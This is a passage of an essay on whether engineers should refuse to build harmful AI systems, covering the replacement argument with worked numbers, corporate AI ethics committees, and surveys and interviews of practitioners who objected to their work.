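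Barnett and colleagues answer the counterexamples by arguing that nuclear power had substitutes, and that it is too early to judge human cloning, which would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Both explanations are sensible, but a theory becomes hard to test when every exception to it is explained away. Even their best case, nuclear weapons, is mixed. Restraint neither prevented nor abolished these weapons, but it greatly limited their spread. Only nine countries have them, and many others that could have built them chose not to.

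The essay also concedes that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This matters a good deal to people who have to live through the change, because a ten-year delay would, for example, take a 57-year-old support worker to retirement age.

Inevitability alone can't justify hastening anything. If full automation were both inevitable and terrible, the sensible thing would be to delay it for as long as possible, so the argument depends on full automation being desirable. Barnett and colleagues say that the benefits will probably far outweigh the downsides, but they don't say who would get the benefits or how people would live once nobody needed their work. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, about a third of respondents hoped that the gains from AI would be widely shared, but nothing in the essay's account of invention suggests that this is inevitable.

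Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects what he calls "total technological determinism". His title compares the founders' view to the Calvinist doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago, who also co-founded an AI company, thinks people can practise differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. On this view, a builder could work on tools that keep people involved, even if others are trying to remove people. The main dispute is whether such tools would survive competition from full automation, and the historical examples of the telephone and the Aztecs cannot settle it.

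More modest versions of the inevitability argument are common. Darius, in the study by Anthis and colleagues, expected people to keep building larger AI models "whether that's good or bad" and added, "It's not for me to judge." He may well have been right about the models, but expecting people to do something is no reason to stop judging it, especially for someone who works in the field.

### Would someone else build it?

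Mechanize's essay combines the claim that the technology is inevitable with the replacement argument, the claim that refusing to build a system is pointless because someone else would build it anyway. Either claim can be true without the other. An engineer may be easy to replace on a product that wasn't inevitable, and an inevitable technology may arrive years later if one exceptional team refuses to build it.

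Competition also discourages companies from holding back. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that AI companies didn't want to destroy the world but didn't trust one another to stop. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to and want to win against each other", and that holding a model back is expensive when they must keep raising money.

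A little arithmetic shows what the argument requires. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *p* the probability that it happens if a worker stays, and *q* the probability that it happens if she refuses. The expected harm is *p* × *H* in one case and *q* × *H* in the other, so her refusal prevents

(*p* − *q*) × *H*.

In an example with invented numbers, a refund agent that wrongly turns away 2,000 customers who are each owed $60 would cause $120,000 of harm.

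| The engineer's position | *p* | *q* | Expected harm that refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm can replace her at once | 0.90 | 0.90 | $0 |
| The firm may struggle to replace her | 0.90 | 0.80 | $12,000 |
| She would probably fix the fault if she stayed | 0.60 | 0.90 | −$36,000 |

The replacement argument is correct only when *p* and *q* are equal. People usually make the weaker claim that someone else would *probably* build the agent, which shows only that *q* is high. Even a small gap between *p* and *q* can matter. If the agent served a thousand times as many customers and the harm were $120 million, lowering the probability by one percentage point would prevent $1.2 million of expected harm.

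The negative figure means that refusing makes things worse, because a careful engineer can do more good inside the project than outside it. That is a respectable reason to stay, but it holds only if she would fix the fault and her manager would let her. If she stays for this reason and then fixes nothing, her *p* is 0.90, the same as everyone else's.

The formula uses the same figure for harm whoever builds the agent, but the harm may be greater if the engineer's replacement is careless. Suppose her refusal cuts the probability of launch from 0.90 to 0.80 but raises the harm from $120,000 to $150,000. Expected harm then rises from $108,000 to $120,000. The formula also leaves out the good the agent would do, such as faster refunds for everyone else, and what the engineer would lose by refusing.

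Nobody knows *q*. An engineer can roughly estimate it from how many people have her skills, whether a competitor already sells the same thing, and how long her employer took to fill the last vacancy. She also has a reason to guess high, since a high *q* lets her keep her salary without thinking worse of herself. Mechanize's essay gives some evidence against an extremely high guess, because it ends with an advertisement inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". A company wouldn't pay engineers to accelerate something if they made no difference to its speed.

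Agents that write code may push *q* up. When Claude writes more than 90% of a company's new code, a programmer's refusal to write some of it may hardly slow the project. The people who choose the project, review the agent's work or approve the launch are harder to replace with agents, so their refusals may come to matter more.

### Delay, and many refusals together

Even when someone else is certain to build the agent, replacing the person who refuses takes time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a finished agent will eliminate 50 support jobs that each pay $3,000 a month. An engineer refuses to build it, and the firm needs three months to find someone else. Together, the 50 workers earn another $450,000 in that time. The formula still gives zero for this refusal because it doesn't account for delays in the harm.

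Delay can also give people time to prepare, as Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer who signed the pause letter, hoped it would. Another, anonymous signatory would not have given up the benefits of the industrial revolution or the internet, but wished that people had understood and dealt with their side effects sooner. Barnett and colleagues would reply that delay also harms people, because if full automation leads to new medical cures, some patients will die waiting for them. This is a fair objection to delaying medical research, but a much weaker one to delaying an agent that answers refund requests, unless one accepts that every piece of automation brings the cures closer.

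Several refusals together can also stop a project. Imagine that 20 engineers could build the agent and that the firm will drop it if at least six refuse. One engineer's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly five others refuse. If she puts the chance of that at 8%, and the launch would otherwise go ahead, then *p* − *q* is 0.08. With the original harm of $120,000, her refusal prevents $9,600 of expected harm, although it most likely won't change the outcome. That figure also depends on what her colleagues believe. If all the engineers are sure that nobody else will refuse, none of them will, and the replacement argument becomes true because they believed it.

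In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover argued against the idea that tiny contributions to a harm don't count. He imagined 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits who each steal one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a share of the harm. Similarly, an engineer who writes one module of an agent can't escape all responsibility by pointing out that the module is small.

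Each company that uses the replacement argument says that if it stopped, its rivals would continue, and its rivals say the same about it. A joint agreement could in principle remove this reason to continue for all of them. Reiner thought the pause letter at least gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed that they had slowed down, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver human-level AI would let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them.

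### George the chemist

All these replies rest on the assumption that a refusal is worth whatever it prevents. The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned that assumption in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) with the story of George, a newly qualified chemist. George is in poor health, has small children, and can't find a job. An older colleague offers him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if George turns the job down, it will go to someone with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more zealously.

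If only outcomes count, George should take the job, because his family gets an income and the research goes more slowly. In the formula, *p* is lower than *q*, so refusing would make things worse. Williams doubted that this was right. He objected to treating George as only a channel for outcomes, whose convictions can be added up and outweighed like anything else. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do, and that asking George to set aside the commitments on which he has built his life is an attack on his integrity.

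The obvious objection is that George would be protecting his own integrity at other people's expense. If his refusal leads to more effective weapons, his integrity will do little for the people they kill. Williams later answered the charge of self-indulgence by distinguishing people who act on their convictions from people who are mainly concerned with how virtuous they look to themselves. This distinction helps to defend George's motives but doesn't change the effects of his refusal, and philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give each.

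Few automation agents resemble chemical weapons, and an engineer who believes that automating support work is good on balance doesn't act against her convictions by building an agent to do it. The chemical weapons case is relevant to an engineer who thinks it is wrong to build an agent but does so only because a colleague otherwise would. Even if she is right about the colleague, she still built the agent and is one of the people who should answer for it.

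She could also stay and object. A government offered Erik's company a project to automate a university's scholarship decisions. Erik, who took part in the study by Anthis and colleagues, blocked the idea and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad one, even though his company stood to lose the work. Another supplier may have taken the project, but hearing the objection from someone who could have profited at least gave the government a reason to reconsider.

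## What companies do with ethical concerns

Erik could take his objection to the client himself, but an engineer in a large firm usually has to persuade colleagues first. Suppose an engineer working on the refund agent notices that it turns away customers who write poor English more often than other customers. She has to get her concern to someone who can delay the launch, in a form that person will accept, while there is still time to act. Interviews with technology staff, mostly from before agents were common, show concerns failing to meet each of these conditions.

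### Finding someone whose job it is

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on "responsible AI", the usual corporate name for efforts to prevent AI from doing harm (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020). Eleven did this work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. One said that raising unfairness tended to prompt the question "Whose job is this?"

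Their organisations most commonly acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some staff made use of this, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out. One took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Raising a concern could therefore lead to action, but often because somebody did unpaid work that didn't count in their performance review.

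Companies that hire people for this work have trouble deciding where to put them. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics. These "ethics owners" could plausibly belong to the legal, policy, research, product or other departments. They might report to a chief technical officer, who would probably treat the refund problem as a bug, or to the company's top lawyer, who would probably treat it as a liability.

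Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, call ethics staff at technology companies "ethics entrepreneurs", because they have to win support for new practices they have no authority to impose. The study draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews may miss the worst disputes.

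Most ethics staff described product teams as agreeable, but an agreeable team could still ignore them. Siva, a director at a large company, had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Six replies are far too few to give a meaningful percentage, but product managers are the people an ethics team most needs to reach.

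### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Product managers usually controlled the time and money that ethics work needed. To find out how the refund agent handles poor English, someone has to collect and label test messages, and the money may have to come out of the product's budget. Ethics staff met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, found people in a hurry to "get this thing out" rather than hostile. Morgan, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would back an ethics team that was delaying somebody's product.

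Teams often made things harder by asking for advice late, such as after training a model but before releasing it. Staff had better experiences reviewing products during design, when their suggestions could still shape them. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would prevent most of the annoyance.

Companies judged product teams by figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had to argue in the same terms. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to look for proof that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He saw no such proof during his internship.

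A financial target can make a harm look like a success. If the refund agent wrongly refuses $60 each to 500 customers, the shop keeps $30,000, and its managers may see that money as savings. The harm shows up in the shop's accounts only if the customers complain or go elsewhere. An engineer who has to prove that the fault loses money may therefore fail, even though she is right about the harm.

Some ethics staff avoided ethical terms. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product. This approach is sensible when the harm is also a defect, such as an agent misreading its customers, but it offers little to a support worker who loses her job to an agent that works well.

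Even a concern that has won support can disappear when a company reorganises its teams. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. Ethics staff rely on personal relationships, so they can lose months of work in each reorganisation, and a new manager may never hear of the concerns they raised.

People who raise ethical concerns take a personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to find a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle with nothing to protect him. Interviewees often said that colleagues from marginalised groups felt such pressure more. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

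Ali and colleagues call the overall pattern decoupling, a term from organisational sociology for a gap between a firm's formal policies and what it does or achieves. A company can publish principles, employ sincere people to apply them and still launch the products it would have launched anyway. In the study, whether anyone fixed a problem often depended on who happened to be on the product team.

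### When a number counts for more than a person

An engineer who finds someone to listen to her concern may still need a measurement to support it. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023 and links this preference for measurement to status, since ethics work gains respect when it looks more like engineering. The technologists tended to see building systems as the real work and ethics forms as a chore. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete the release paperwork and then had to do it every time.

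One engineer disliked his organisation's model card because another person might answer its questions differently. His team was writing software to fill in much of the card automatically, and he hadn't decided whether a person needed to answer the questions at all. But differences between people's answers are useful, because they may show that the team has never agreed on what the model is for.

Another of Widder's interviewees worked on virtual reality software that showed users a pair of white hands. She was the only woman of colour on her team, and she asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the product with one hand. She cited research suggesting that inclusive products bring users back. When that failed, she explained what it was like to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues replied that nobody had asked for the change, and the team made the hands grey.

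Widder reads this as a firm dismissing knowledge from personal experience. That is partly right, but the published research didn't persuade the firm either. She lacked a paying customer with the same request. Having one would also have helped at IBM, where clients' worries moved risks up the list. A team that made a body-scanning health app gave more attention to personal reactions. Its members volunteered to test the scanner themselves and designed a tutorial to prepare users for results that might shock them. One of them attributed this care to a shared passion for the customer.

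Numbers are useful because a single account can't show how common a fault is, and a manager will find it harder to dismiss a test that anyone can repeat. Widder acknowledges this and gives the example of Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's measurements of how facial-recognition errors varied with gender and skin type, which people later cited in testimony to the US Congress.

Widder makes the stronger claim that relying on numbers makes ethics work more respectable exactly to the extent that it pushes personal experience aside. The interviews can't establish such an exact trade-off, and the two kinds of evidence often depend on each other. For example, somebody has to suspect that an AI agent that handles refunds misreads poor English before anyone tests for it, and that person will probably be a support worker who reads the complaints.

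### What meetings show that interviews miss

Metcalf and colleagues did ethnographic fieldwork as well as interviews. Nearly every meeting of ethics owners they attended turned to the problem of getting ethics into the annual performance reviews that decide people's careers. At industry events, they routinely heard speakers present ethics as self-regulation that would prevent government intervention, a motive an employee might well leave out when describing her own job to an interviewer.

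Widder watched a group discuss AI ethics and noticed that they kept citing popular books and half-remembered studies to support their points. Ali and colleagues spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. But people at such gatherings already care about ethics, or at least want to seem to. Researchers would learn more from an ordinary product meeting in which a team decides what to leave out of the next release.

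Metcalf and colleagues borrow an example of this kind from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied communications between engineers and managers at NASA before the *Challenger* shuttle disaster of 1986. She found that staff had followed their procedures responsibly, and that over time those procedures had led them to treat signs of danger as normal. Interviews after the disaster might easily have made this slow change look like a case of reckless managers ignoring clear warnings.

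A product team could drift in the same way. It might accept wrong refusals in 3% of cases during a trial of the refund agent, 4% when a new model arrives and 5% in the rush before Christmas. Each increase looks minor, and nobody deliberately decides that 5% is acceptable. Metcalf and colleagues think technology companies are more exposed to this drift than NASA was, because NASA at least had a clear idea of which losses were intolerable.

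### Deals that committees turned down

Some companies give a committee the power to say no. In 2021 the news agency Reuters interviewed the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM for a report that Claims Journal (2021) republished. They described these decisions:

| Committee | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" | AI that helps a financial firm decide whom to lend to | Refused in October 2020 |
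| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council | New services that read people's emotions | Held back in 2020 |
| Google Cloud's "Iced Tea" | Thirteen more emotions for a tool that labels photos of faces | Blocked |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | Released in February 2021 with restrictions |
| IBM's AI ethics board | Facial recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings | Declined early in the pandemic |

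Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share of it. But Lemonaid, a group of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against a lending deal because the system would learn from past lending and might repeat its discrimination. The group had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year. This time it also told the sales team to skip all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could address the problem.

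Lemonaid reviewed potential deals, so it could refuse one before anyone had built a product or announced a release date. Ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study often had to argue against a product that was nearly finished. Microsoft's panel debated existing voice-copying software for more than two years and consulted the company's president, then required checks that people had agreed to have their voices copied.

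All these accounts come from executives who ran or sat on the committees and had good reason to choose flattering examples. The executives don't say how many proposals the committees approved. Nothing in the report suggests that an ordinary employee's objection started any of the reviews, so the report is better evidence that a formal procedure can stop a deal than that employee dissent can.

One point in favour of the lending refusal is that Google kept it private until Reuters asked, so it can't have been a response to public anger about that deal. But the refusal was not permanent. Lemonaid told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit products someday, once research into unfair bias had advanced enough.

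### What the committees do now

Microsoft reviews sensitive uses of AI. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), these are uses that could greatly affect people's opportunities, safety or human rights, and teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about them. Employees can also raise concerns through an anonymous channel. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of which concerned agents. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

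Those figures show that many cases, now including agents, go through the procedure, but not how often a review stops one. Microsoft has said that it declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023). But Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Sensitive Uses team as providing "hands-on counseling", which sounds closer to advice than to a veto. Good advice during development may prevent more harm than a veto over finished products, if teams have to follow the advice.

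According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Central experts and several other forums review the applications that Google builds on those models. The AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the parent company's board, but it only gives recommendations. It is unclear whether Lemonaid and Iced Tea still meet, under those names or others, or who would now have the final say on a lending deal. Google also updated the AI Principles that guide its reviews in 2025, and a company can change the rules a committee applies in this way without changing the committee's powers.

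IBM still had its AI ethics board when Lee and colleagues studied its agent developers, but it is not clear how often the board now turns clients away.

A committee also depends on people who notice problems and bring them forward, and companies can cut those people while keeping the committee. Microsoft and Amazon had both reduced their AI ethics teams by March 2023, Bove (2023) reported in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*. Microsoft said in its defence, which Widder quotes, that it had moved people from a central team into product teams. That could bring ethics staff closer to the early decisions they want to influence, but it could also leave them working for the managers whose launches they might need to delay.

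### A real check or a shield for the firm

On the favourable reading, internal ethics work is a check on the company. Committees have turned down money, and volunteers have investigated biased models before release. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at firms that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly welcomed this, and one said it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed.

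Critics think companies' ethics work mainly protects their reputations, and call it "ethics washing". Some insiders partly agree. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Nearly all the ethics owners they interviewed said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. Jascha Galaski of the campaign group Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters it was unrealistic to expect companies' committees to become truly independent.

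Both readings can be true of the same committee, because a firm that fears scandal has a selfish reason to stop products that might cause one. Biased lending and facial recognition were already notorious by 2020, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made the same decisions as Google and IBM. The two readings predict different decisions about harms that are profitable, legal and unlikely to reach a newspaper. If a committee delays the refund agent to help customers who write poor English and seldom complain, concern for reputation doesn't explain much of that decision.

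Published examples can't settle the matter. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so the public record probably leaves out some successes. It leaves out failures too, since companies tend to keep quiet about biases their own researchers find until someone outside exposes them. Records of what a firm did in the months between an internal finding and its exposure would be excellent evidence if outsiders could see them.

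A count of refusals would be hard to interpret. A committee that rejects one proposal in a hundred may approve proposals with little scrutiny, or teams may fear it so much that they drop their bad ideas before submitting them. Counts of ignored advice are also hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That means most auditors had been ignored at least once, not that companies ignored 80% of audits.

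Knowing what happens when a committee and a senior executive disagree would be more informative. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held for people interested in responsible AI, several of the 13 discussion groups brought up the power to veto a system. They wanted individual employees, internal committees, investors and board members all to have this power, and they wanted nobody to be able to overrule a veto. An absolute veto for every employee would be unworkable, because one mistaken objection could end a useful project. A committee veto would be more practical if only the board could overturn it and had to give written reasons, which an outside auditor could check.

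An auditor could also track the careers of employees who raised concerns. If their pay and promotions keep up with those of colleagues who kept quiet, that suggests the firm wants to hear about problems. If they tend to leave within a year, other employees will notice, and the committee will receive fewer concerns no matter how much formal power it has.

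## What individual practitioners do when they object

Many engineers work for firms without an ethics committee and must decide for themselves how far to take an objection. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on, what they did, and how it ended. The survey drew 115 responses between May and August 2022, and 21 of the respondents also gave interviews.

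Most of the interviewees were building "smart" software, but only one worked for a very large technology company at the time. Others worked in banking, insurance, construction or humanitarian aid, and several were contractors or consultants who had to satisfy clients.

### Many worries about the military, few about jobs

Seventeen engineers wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Only three worried about job losses, including one who thought the system "could very well put some people out of a job".

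Widder and colleagues gave respondents no list of harms to choose from and no definition of "ethical", so the low figure for job losses can't be a result of how a questionnaire sorted the options, as it might be at IBM. Some engineers did think about other workers. Four described software for monitoring people who still had jobs, including a system that observed how well grocery stockers stayed on task.

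The respondents volunteered, so the counts don't measure how common any concern is among engineers in general. The survey also closed about three months before the release of ChatGPT, and engineers might well mention job losses more often now.

### From a wrong number to a whole business

The concerns also differed in scope, meaning how much of the firm's plans they called into question:

| Scope | One engineer's concern | What would resolve it |
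|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation of crane safety contained an error | Correcting the data |
| A feature | Rounding map coordinates would deny some people insurance | Changing or dropping the feature |
| A product | A model would find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | Ending the contract |
| The firm's purpose | The company made payday loans | Closing the company or changing its business |

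Wider concerns are harder to resolve because someone has to give up more. A firm that sells crane simulations already wants them to be right, so an engineer who reports an error is helping it. But objecting to a feature means opposing the manager or client who asked for it, and objecting to a whole product threatens the firm's income. The engineer at the payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, since "you're actually asking to shut down the business". He imagined telling the founders he would leave unless they closed the company, and the founders telling him to leave.

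One engineer raised both the crane problem and the insurance problem. When he reported the crane error, serious crane accidents had been in the news and everyone was nervous. The firm launched a big investigation and traced the error to a data entry mistake. When he objected to the insurance feature, his manager threatened to fire him. He was presumably about as persuasive both times, which suggests that the scope of the concern mattered, although he was also dealing with different people.

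The same scale applies to a refund agent. Misreading dates is a bug, while a rule that stops customers from reaching a human is a feature. An engineer who objects because the agent will replace support staff is objecting to the product, or to the firm's purpose if her employer sells only such agents. This makes job loss one of the hardest concerns to resolve, since the client may be buying the agent to save on wages.

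Even small concerns can go unaddressed if a fix costs money. One respondent said that firms outside the technology industry only cared about "business continuity" and invested little in maintaining code that more or less worked.

### Offering a fix, or a reason the manager will accept

One engineer objected to flood insurance software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, because it could wrongly tell some owners that they didn't qualify. He suggested adding a "maybe" to the yes and no answers, so that someone would check properties on the boundary. He had lost belongings in a flood and knew what the insurance was worth. The client told him that she didn't care and that he just needed to do it. His manager then reprimanded him for speaking out of turn, and he quit after he was threatened with being fired.

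Another engineer had a more sympathetic manager but still didn't get the change he wanted. The manager wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them would install it on their personal phones. The engineer proposed a geofence, a virtual boundary around the work site, with tracking switched off whenever someone was outside it. The manager agreed that the firm couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the geofence, saying it was too much work.

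One machine-learning researcher got his project changed without raising his ethical objections. The project was to develop facial identification, which works out who is in a picture. He was worried about bias and surveillance, and he couldn't think of a use for identification that didn't raise ethical problems. He told his managers that the team was too short-staffed for it, and they agreed to work on facial verification instead, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person.

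That is a success, because verification is much less useful for picking strangers out of a crowd. But if the managers believed staffing was the problem, they may return to identification once they can hire more people.

Cost may often be a better argument than ethics. For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) collected 17 cases from practitioners in which a team had dropped an AI system or, in the practitioner's opinion, should have. Technical problems during development were a factor in 14 cases, limited resources in nine, and ethical concerns in three. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits what the face researcher seems to have guessed about his managers. In five cases, the organisation carried on against the practitioner's judgement. One practitioner had warned a client that AI might invent details when extracting information from leases, but the client "favored an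 AI-integrated solution first".

### Ultimatums and reassignment

An engineer who worked on hospital software thought that a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Managers then reassessed whether the update was necessary. The ultimatum may have done more than prompt that reassessment, but Widder and colleagues don't report whether the update later went ahead. It probably helped that he objected to the rush and not to the software itself.

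Ultimatums had mixed results, depending on how much the firm needed the person making them and how broad the concern was. One interviewee thought managers would take more notice if they risked losing "a big chunk of employees", which is the idea behind collective protest.

Some engineers asked for other work. One who was reassigned said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." Reassignment can satisfy an engineer's conscience, but it may not change anything for the people the project affects. It is also easier at a firm with many other projects. One respondent's company had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use, so staff didn't have to argue their case each time.

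Others did the work badly on purpose. An engineer who had to build a way around spam filters wrote a poor version, and another pretended to finish a task. A third suspected that the telecoms software he was improving helped the US National Security Agency track people. He felt powerless because the product was already in use, so he put less effort into his work.

Secret resistance has serious drawbacks, even if it is easy to sympathise with the practitioners who resort to it. Managers never hear the objection, so they can't respond to it or learn from it. Bad work can also hurt people the practitioner never meant to harm. If an engineer building a refund agent secretly sabotages its order search because she objects to replacing support staff, customers may not get their refunds.

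### What happened after people left

People usually resigned only after a manager had rejected a fix or a compromise. Some left and saw no change. One respondent raised concerns with executives, started an ethics discussion group and eventually left "after seeing no progress". Another turned down a contract, and the company hired someone else. The respondent later felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job.

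In two cases, a departure may have ended the project. The engineer who had proposed the geofence, a contractor, resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. He thought that a resignation could give a client "cold feet" because it makes a consulting firm look incapable of managing the work. The other project was the model for finding people likely to take on unsustainable debt. The data scientist who left it said that nobody else on the project had any serious skill in software development, and couldn't imagine that the firm had managed to deploy the model.

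Neither case is certain, because the contractor heard the news second-hand and the data scientist inferred the outcome from what the team could do. If both are right, the resignations worked because the projects were fragile and lost someone they needed, not because anybody accepted the ethical argument. The two cases would also be counterexamples to the replacement argument, at least for small teams. But small teams may be less fragile now that agents can write much of their code.

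What Widder and colleagues call "feet voting" most often meant refusing a job before it began, by declining an offer, dropping out of the interviews or ignoring the advertisement. Many respondents found this easier than resigning, though one mentioned "the big bag of money" he was giving up. Past experience could also limit people's options. An engineer who had built war simulations was most attractive to other companies that built them, and another thought he might have to move to a different state to avoid defence work. Employers learn very little from this kind of refusal, because people who never apply don't explain why.

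### Money, visas and seniority

Refusing is much easier for people who can afford to lose their income. Respondents who had acted on their concerns mentioned savings, low debts and having nobody else to support. One had received life-insurance money after his father's death and didn't need the salary. When asked what had made it harder to act, others mentioned their families, high prices, or simply "Money." A data-visualisation practitioner interviewed for *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026) wouldn't tell people to turn down work "that they need to put food on the table", and suggested doing such a job as honestly as possible.

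Some immigrants may keep quiet about their objections even if their employer never threatens them, because losing a job can mean losing the right to stay in the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which are tied to employment. One interviewee said that Indian engineers on this visa who lose their jobs have very little time to find another before they must leave, so they take "whatever is available". He himself would leave a job only if he had another lined up.

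Seniority helps practitioners act on their objections, up to a point. The respondent who got reassigned attributed this partly to being senior, and one interviewee suggested rising into leadership and changing the firm from there. But he said people who do this have to compromise their ideals "quite heavily" on the way up. They may therefore approve many things they dislike before they have the power to object.

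Objecting can also damage a career without any formal punishment. One interviewee, who worked on a job-matching app in the humanitarian sector, was worried that nobody was vetting the employers properly. He quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers and asked them to spend more on the problem or slow down. A director told him that he couldn't be fired because he was under contract, but that the aid sector was small and his career there was "pretty much over".

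Some respondents found it harder to confront a boss they liked. The face researcher said that working remotely had made it easier to object because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Several people suffered severe distress. The engineer from the crane and insurance cases vomited in the car park before work because of what his employer was asking him to do. The data scientist on the debt model spent weeks in bed with depression. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described a more gradual exhaustion, which the study calls ethical fatigue. One was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always came back to performance targets and delivery dates. This fatigue could make a firm appear to have fewer ethical problems, because the people who used to mention them had given up.

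### What developers say they would do

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a survey of 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area, which a polling firm ran by smartphone in mid-2024. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though the paper gives no exact percentage.

The survey also asked respondents what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms through their work, for example by building a security feature that someone could use for surveillance. Of those who answered, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. In 2026, the trade publication IT Brew described the 74% as "three-fourths of software developers."

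The figures in the news report match those in the paper, but they support a weaker conclusion than the headline does. Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory and say the sample isn't perfectly representative even of developers. The example is also ambiguous, since many ordinary security features could be used for surveillance. The 74% combines refusing and escalating, which are very different acts. It may also include people who would argue first and then comply, because one of the answers the paper quotes is "I would do it without significant objection". More than half of the developers at social media and advertising firms chose that answer.

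Most importantly, the question was hypothetical, so the results show only what people said they would do. The paper's description of its methods also mentions a question about whether an employer had ever put such pressure on developers and how they had responded. Those answers would be more useful, but the results don't include them. Miklian and Hoelscher therefore go beyond the evidence they present when they conclude that refusing tasks is rare.

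A different hypothetical question produced almost the opposite result. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 225 of 306 machine-learning researchers opposed other people's work on lethal autonomous weapons. Of those 225, 75% said they would actively avoid working on such a project if their organisation took it on, 69% said they would express their concern to a superior, and only 1% said they would do nothing. The two results are compatible, because these researchers had already said they objected and weapons that choose whom to kill are more alarming than a security feature. For the same reasons, neither result measures how willing engineers are to refuse work in general.

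Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that so many developers would comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty, and the belief that someone else would do the work anyway. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax-software company, told IT Brew that developers were afraid of not finding another job, and that people also looked away because they were paid very well. These explanations are plausible, and job pressure fits the engineers who worried about their families and visas, but the survey didn't test them.

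### Two surveys in which speaking up often worked

Larger surveys are more encouraging than the interviews. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, recruited 217 software practitioners through a website that pays research participants. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

Of the survey respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software, a quarter (30 of 121) said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem. When asked how often sharing their views with more senior colleagues had influenced the final product, 31 of 116 said rarely or never, and the other 85 said more often.

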